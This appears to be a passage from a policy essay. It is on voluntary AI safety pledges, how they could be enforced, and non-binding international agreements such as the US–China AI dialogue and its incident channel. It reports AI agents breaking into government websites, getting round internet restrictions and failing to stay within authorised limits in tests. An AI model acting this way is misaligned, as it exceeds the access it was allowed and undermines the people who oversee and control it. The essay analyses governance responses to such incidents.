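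OpenAI went further in September. It said it would pause training, evaluation and other work that let its most capable models use tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the trigger was an agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on CNBC the day after that news, as Rugaber and colleagues report. Later in the autumn, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks.

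These decisions are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop for a while, contrary to the view that competition makes this impossible. Postponing a flagship release is expensive. Anthropic paused work six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so the written promise was a poor guide to what the company would do.

Companies may not do the same every time. OpenAI made each of its pauses after its agents had broken into something or escaped a restriction, not because it had reached a limit it had set beforehand. Some of the incidents were public, and voters, Congress and the FTC were paying close attention. The August pauses were short and overlapped, so neither company lost much ground to the other. It would be harder for a company to pause for a year, or to pause while its rivals were about to release something better.

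OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves when it was safe to start again. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. OpenAI's safeguards may well have been good enough by then, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word. The auditors promised in the Accord would not have changed this unless OpenAI let them publish their findings.

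### How a pledge becomes enforceable

Consumer-protection law offers one way to enforce a company's voluntary promises. In the early years of the web, most American websites had no duty to publish a privacy policy, but many did, and the FTC sued companies whose practices contradicted their policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information. Facebook settled and accepted a legally binding order. The FTC later concluded that the company had broken that order, and in 2019 it obtained a $5 billion penalty.

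The same could happen with the Accord. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the American law firm Baker Botts, notes that the pledge has no formal enforcement mechanism but that federal agencies are looking for ways to apply older laws. Trump's Super Intelligence Task Force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. One of its vice chairs is Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who is already investigating several developers. He would have a fairly simple case against a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls. Investors could also sue a listed company that had misled them about something that affected its share price.

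A case about vague wording would be much harder. The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead customers and mattered to their choices, and a company could dispute what counts as "robust". Both sides could cite the Accord's text. Eastland notes that it describes what companies "should" do but also contains the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A first offence usually leads to an order rather than a fine, as it did for Facebook, so a fine may come only years after the original breach.

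Contracts can bind a company more quickly and don't require a regulator. A hospital buying a model could require the developer to have an annual outside audit and report any break-in within three days. If the developer broke either term, the hospital could cancel or claim damages. Federal agencies, as customers, could insist on the same terms without a new law on frontier models. But a contract protects only those who sign it. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in the incident, and a contract between OpenAI and an American hospital would not have helped it.

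A law that makes a voluntary pledge mandatory applies to every company in its scope, whether or not the company made the pledge. California's SB 53 did this with the safety frameworks that some companies had begun to publish voluntarily, and the state can now seek a penalty from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. If a company put a promise to pause in its framework, that promise would be enforceable. The company could still remove it, but would have to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

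One drawback of enforcement is that lawyers will advise companies to promise less. A company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write "we will consider pausing" where it might once have written "we will pause". The phrase "will aim to" in the December statement looks like similar caution, even though it carried no fine. A law can avoid this problem by setting minimum requirements, as Illinois's SB 315 does by requiring outside audits whether or not a company has offered one.

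### How a pledge can delay a statute

The Accord allows for a law of that kind. It says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have already hired auditors would spend little to comply with such a law, and legislators could learn from a year of voluntary audits which audits were useful.

But a pledge can also remove the pressure for a law. Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules while responding to public concern. Common Dreams reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress introduce bills with mandatory safeguards. OpenAI made a related argument in 2025, when it asked California to give it credit for testing it had voluntarily agreed to do.

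The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Washington in 2023 are an uncomfortable precedent, because they were meant to fill the gap until regulation arrived, and more than three years later Congress has not passed any for frontier models. It would be unfair to blame the commitments for all of that, since Congress passes few laws on technology of any kind. The EU, where many of the same companies sell their products, adopted the AI Act a year after the commitments were made.

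The Accord shows little sign so far of having slowed the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's outline of 19 November, seven weeks after the signing, added audit requirements to the bill, and Amodei published his own proposals for legislation soon afterwards. Supporters of a statute will have a fresh example of a broken promise if companies miss the December and January deadlines. If all six meet them, opponents will argue that a law is unnecessary, although a law would also cover frontier developers that never signed and any company that later changed its mind.

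## Non-binding agreements between governments

Governments also make promises to each other that nobody can enforce, such as declarations, joint codes and understandings between leaders. Almost all agreements between governments on frontier AI so far are of this kind.

### Why governments choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal explain in their 2000 paper why states often prefer soft law even when they could negotiate a treaty. Soft law is quicker to agree on, because officials argue less over wording that nobody can use against them in court, and no parliament has to approve it. States also give up less sovereignty, meaning control over their own affairs. A treaty on frontier AI, unlike a declaration, might let foreign inspectors into a laboratory or require a parliament to pass a particular law.

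Governments also choose non-binding agreements because of uncertainty, a reason that applies strongly to AI. They do not know which dangers will matter or which tests will detect them. A non-binding agreement lets them learn and change course without another round of ratification. It also makes compromise easier between states that want different things, since each can emphasize different parts of a loosely worded text.

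Punishing a breach also hurts the country that imposes the penalty. Suppose the two sides to an agreement together lose 20 units from each breach, and one happens in 30 per cent of years, for an average loss of 6 a year. A binding version adds tariffs that increase their combined loss by 14 after each breach. If the threat of tariffs cuts breaches to 20 per cent of years, the average loss rises to 0.2 × 34, or 6.8. The binding version is better only if it cuts breaches to below about 18 per cent of years. Threats deter deliberate breaches more than accidents, so a penalty for concealing an AI agent's break-in would probably achieve more than a penalty for the break-in itself.

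The main weakness of non-binding agreements is credibility, because a government gives up little by making a promise it can drop without legal consequences. A sceptic would add that states tend to sign up to what they already intended to do. The number of signatures on an AI declaration therefore matters less than whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed | Safety in the text | What followed |
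|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The main subject | Government testing institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement, without China | One of three aims, with innovation and inclusion | A network of institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or the UK | One aim among many, including jobs and energy use | A fund for AI in the public interest |
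| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US, the UK and China | Secure and trustworthy AI, through voluntary measures | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools |

The declaration from Bletchley Park in England warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not oblige anyone to prevent that harm. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States announced new government institutes to test frontier models, and the participants backed a new, regular scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The summit was only partly responsible for the British institute, which grew out of a task force the government had set up some months earlier.

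In Seoul, ministers promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included a model that could help an amateur obtain a chemical or biological weapon and one that could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals in time for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Companies had also promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and most of them did produce a document.

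More governments signed as the texts called for less on safety. Each host chose its own theme, and the later meetings brought in countries that care more about access to AI, so a loss of interest in the danger would be too simple an explanation. The United States refused the Paris text and then accepted the New Delhi one, which stressed voluntary measures, so its return does not show that it had moved towards binding rules.

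### The Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, wrote a code for companies. Japan began this work, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, as chair in 2023. That October, the G7 leaders published the code, which lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. They include testing models before and after release, reporting serious incidents, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

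At first nobody could tell who was following the code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects statistics and compares policies, opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a long questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

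The scheme gives a customer or an official in a small country one place to compare what developers claim to do. The OECD does not inspect laboratories or grade the answers, so the scheme does not establish whether the claims are true. Developers can also decline to take part without breaking any rule. Several of the companies had also described the same practices in their own safety frameworks, so the code probably changed their reporting more than their practices.

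The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer effect. The organisation included it in its non-binding 2019 principles on AI and revised it in 2023. The Council of Europe's convention and the EU AI Act both use definitions very close to the revised one. Negotiators who had already agreed on a definition in a non-binding text could reuse it in binding ones.

### The network of institutes

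The testing institutes were the most practical product of the early summits, and they soon began to work together. Ten founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They tested the same models and compared results, which showed how much a score depended on details such as the language of the questions and how the tester set up the model, an effect that an institute working alone could have missed.

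Governments then renamed the institutes and their network for political reasons. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name suits a group of technicians who compare methods, and it may have helped to keep the Trump administration involved.

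In 2026 the two leading institutes were both still testing models but had not agreed on a common measure. They gave different estimates of how far Chinese models lag, though both could be right because they examined different sets of models. A treaty that required testing would need much closer agreement between them. The network cannot require members to share results, and membership does not give a member the power to make a developer hand over a model. China, one of the two countries where most frontier models come from, is not a member.

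### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China discuss AI directly. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that their last official talks on the subject before Trump's return took place in May 2024, and finds it remarkable that two years then passed without another round. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments.

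Trade negotiators settled the details in September. China's Commerce Ministry says in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the trade talks, and the ministry says they have already held a first session. This puts senior officials who meet often in charge of the dialogue, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt the talks on AI safety.

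Both governments published their terms at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are almost the same:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
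| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts differed slightly even on terminology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Beijing has continued to write "AI".

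The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the UN should have the central role. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance when he wrote about the dialogue. A dialogue can continue despite this difference because it commits neither side to a next step.

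In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest account of what the talks might cover. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, and said nobody should have illusions about their differences.

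Exchanging testing practices would be useful because China's mandatory assessments concentrate on content, while American testing concentrates on dangerous abilities. Officials could share general methods fairly safely, such as how many attempts to give a model before concluding that it can't do something. Sharing specific cyber tests is riskier, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power station partly shows how to do it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump had set a limit in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He may have meant models and research rather than tests, but an American official who wanted to withhold a testing method could quote him.

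### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These are different rules. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first but probably comply with the other two, unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action.

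"Involved" is just as loose, because it covers both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who has four seconds to approve a machine-generated list. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody defined which decisions had to stay with people.

The Chinese account is more general and does not mention military decisions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI. Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent reported but do not confirm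 it. If a Chinese commander let an AI system choose targets, the US government could cite only an American official's television interview.

The leaders put other things in writing that day. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that they also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and that all three signed up to the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That was easier because American and Soviet leaders had agreed on the same words in 1985. There was also a written precedent on AI. DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance* recalls that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that agreement in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more military activity,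 but the evidence for it is much weaker.

Domestic law could make up for some of what non-binding agreements lack. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military's use of AI, and that Congress has passed neither. The Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command could still keep people in charge, but it will have to decide what it means for people to be "involved" long before diplomats do.

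Trump also said after the meeting that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. He may therefore object much less to a deal with Xi than to the global rules he had rejected in his Shenzhen speech, but he did not name a rule he would accept.

### What an incident channel needs

The channel for AI incidents is the most concrete part of the US–China dialogue. Its main value would be in preventing either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during training, Beijing might blame the US government, and a quick, credible warning could stop officials from retaliating. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone", but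 adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for or what each side would tell the other.

The two governments need a common definition of an incident before officials can know when to call. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet gives none. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That wording would cover an attack on a power grid but might not cover one as minor as the Medicare break-in. Bessent said in September that the governments would go on to discuss which dangers matter most, including uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no state, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

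These agreements also need named people to answer alerts. OpenAI, for example, had no such contact and reported the Medicare break-in to a general inbox. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Governments may keep a duty officer's name secret, but developers would at least need to know which agency to tell.

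A staffed hotline is useless if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. A treaty can create a duty to report, but without one the two sides would need to make reporting a habit before a crisis, which they could do by exchanging minor reports and holding drills.

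Another difficulty with this channel is that it connects governments, while companies hold most of the relevant information. Suppose an American developer notices 90 per cent of the serious break-ins by its agents and reports half of those to Washington, which passes half of the reports on to Beijing. China would learn of about 23 per cent of the break-ins (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a law made the developer report 90 per cent of what it noticed, that figure would rise to about 41 per cent. If an agreed definition also led officials to pass on 90 per cent of the reports, it would rise to about 73 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the US has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, so the gap in reporting from developers to the government is real. A domestic law like the FRONTIER Act would therefore improve the channel without any concession from China.

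### When soft law has hardened

Supporters of these agreements often argue that non-binding rules are a first step towards binding ones, and sometimes they are. For example, governments ran a voluntary system for trade in dangerous chemicals for years before they made it compulsory.

In the 1980s companies were exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with few inspectors. Two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme, issued voluntary guidance and in 1989 added a procedure called prior informed consent. A government that had banned a chemical notified the UN bodies, which sent other governments a summary of the hazards. Each importing country then replied that it would accept the chemical, with or without conditions, or refuse it, and exporting countries were expected to make their companies comply. Every participating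 government named an office to handle the correspondence.

Around 150 countries took part in the voluntary procedure. By the time negotiators began work on a treaty in 1996, they knew how the procedure worked and what its main flaw was, which was that an exporter could ignore a refusal. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, and it entered into force in February 2004, fifteen years after the voluntary procedure began, initially covering 27 chemicals. The convention gave an importing country a legal right to have its refusal respected, but it did not remove the politics. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and a handful of countries have kept white asbestos off the list for years because additions need consensus.

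An accident can make this much faster. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted two conventions on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other covers emergency assistance. The notification convention entered into force a month later, because it needed the consent of only three states.

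The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident defines the accidents it covers, chiefly by whether a release of radioactive material could matter for safety in another country. It also requires each party to name its contact points and to give notice immediately. The US–China channel lacks all three provisions. Negotiators could write the convention over one summer partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subjects in 1984 and 1985, which saved a great deal of drafting. Those guidelines had not led the Soviet Union to report the Chernobyl accident promptly.

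After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed to a duty to warn neighbouring countries of an accident, which places almost no burden on a well-run industry. They took eight years, until 1994, to adopt a convention requiring reactors to be run safely. That duty is weaker, and the convention relies on reports and peer pressure rather than penalties.

Other non-binding agreements have remained non-binding. In November 2002, 93 countries adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, under which members give notice before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket. About 145 countries now subscribe, though China never joined, and Austria runs a central contact point. After more than twenty years the code is still voluntary, and members' reporting has been uneven. A clear subject and named contacts are therefore not enough to turn a practice into law. Missiles are central to the defence of the states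 that own them, and no accident has forced those states to accept binding rules.

The table compares the three cases with a possible duty to report AI incidents to other governments.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear accidents | Missile launches | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did governments try it out before a treaty? | Yes, for nine years | Only on paper | Yes | Barely: the US–China channel is new |
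| Is it clear what to report? | Yes, a list | Fairly | Yes | No |
| Can others detect a failure to report? | Often, at customs | Yes, with radiation monitors | Yes, by radar and satellite | Sometimes |
| Do the leading states accept a duty? | Most do | Yes | No | The US opposes global rules; China has not offered one |
| Was there a shock? | No single one | Chernobyl | No | Several incidents, with slight known harm |

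AI does not look ready on most of these rows. Governments tend to underestimate the problem of detection. Sweden could measure Soviet radiation on its own soil, but Australia did not notice an intruder on its website until the developer told it. A country that notices a break-in may still be unable to tell whose model was responsible.

The prospects are better for a definition and for practice. Officials could agree on a definition fairly quickly if they wanted one, and the channel could start to provide practice. Incident reporting also resembles the successful cases because it doesn't restrict the activity itself. A country could still sell chemicals or run reactors under the conventions, and it could still train frontier models under a duty to report break-ins. A cap on training would be closer to a ban on missiles, and none of the three histories gives reason to expect that a declaration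 will lead to one.

Soft law can also hinder hard law. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) argues that the two sometimes work against each other, as well as serving as alternatives or complements. A government that dislikes the EU AI Act can cite the New Delhi declaration's voluntary measures as the approach its more than 80 signatories prefer, although many of them endorsed it without opposing stricter laws.

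A serious accident could change several rows of the table at once, but governments would still need a text to agree on. In 1986, diplomats started from guidelines that few people had read. Australia and the other countries that want prompt warnings could draft a similar document on AI incidents now, without American or Chinese consent. It would define an incident, list contacts and set a deadline in hours for giving warning.
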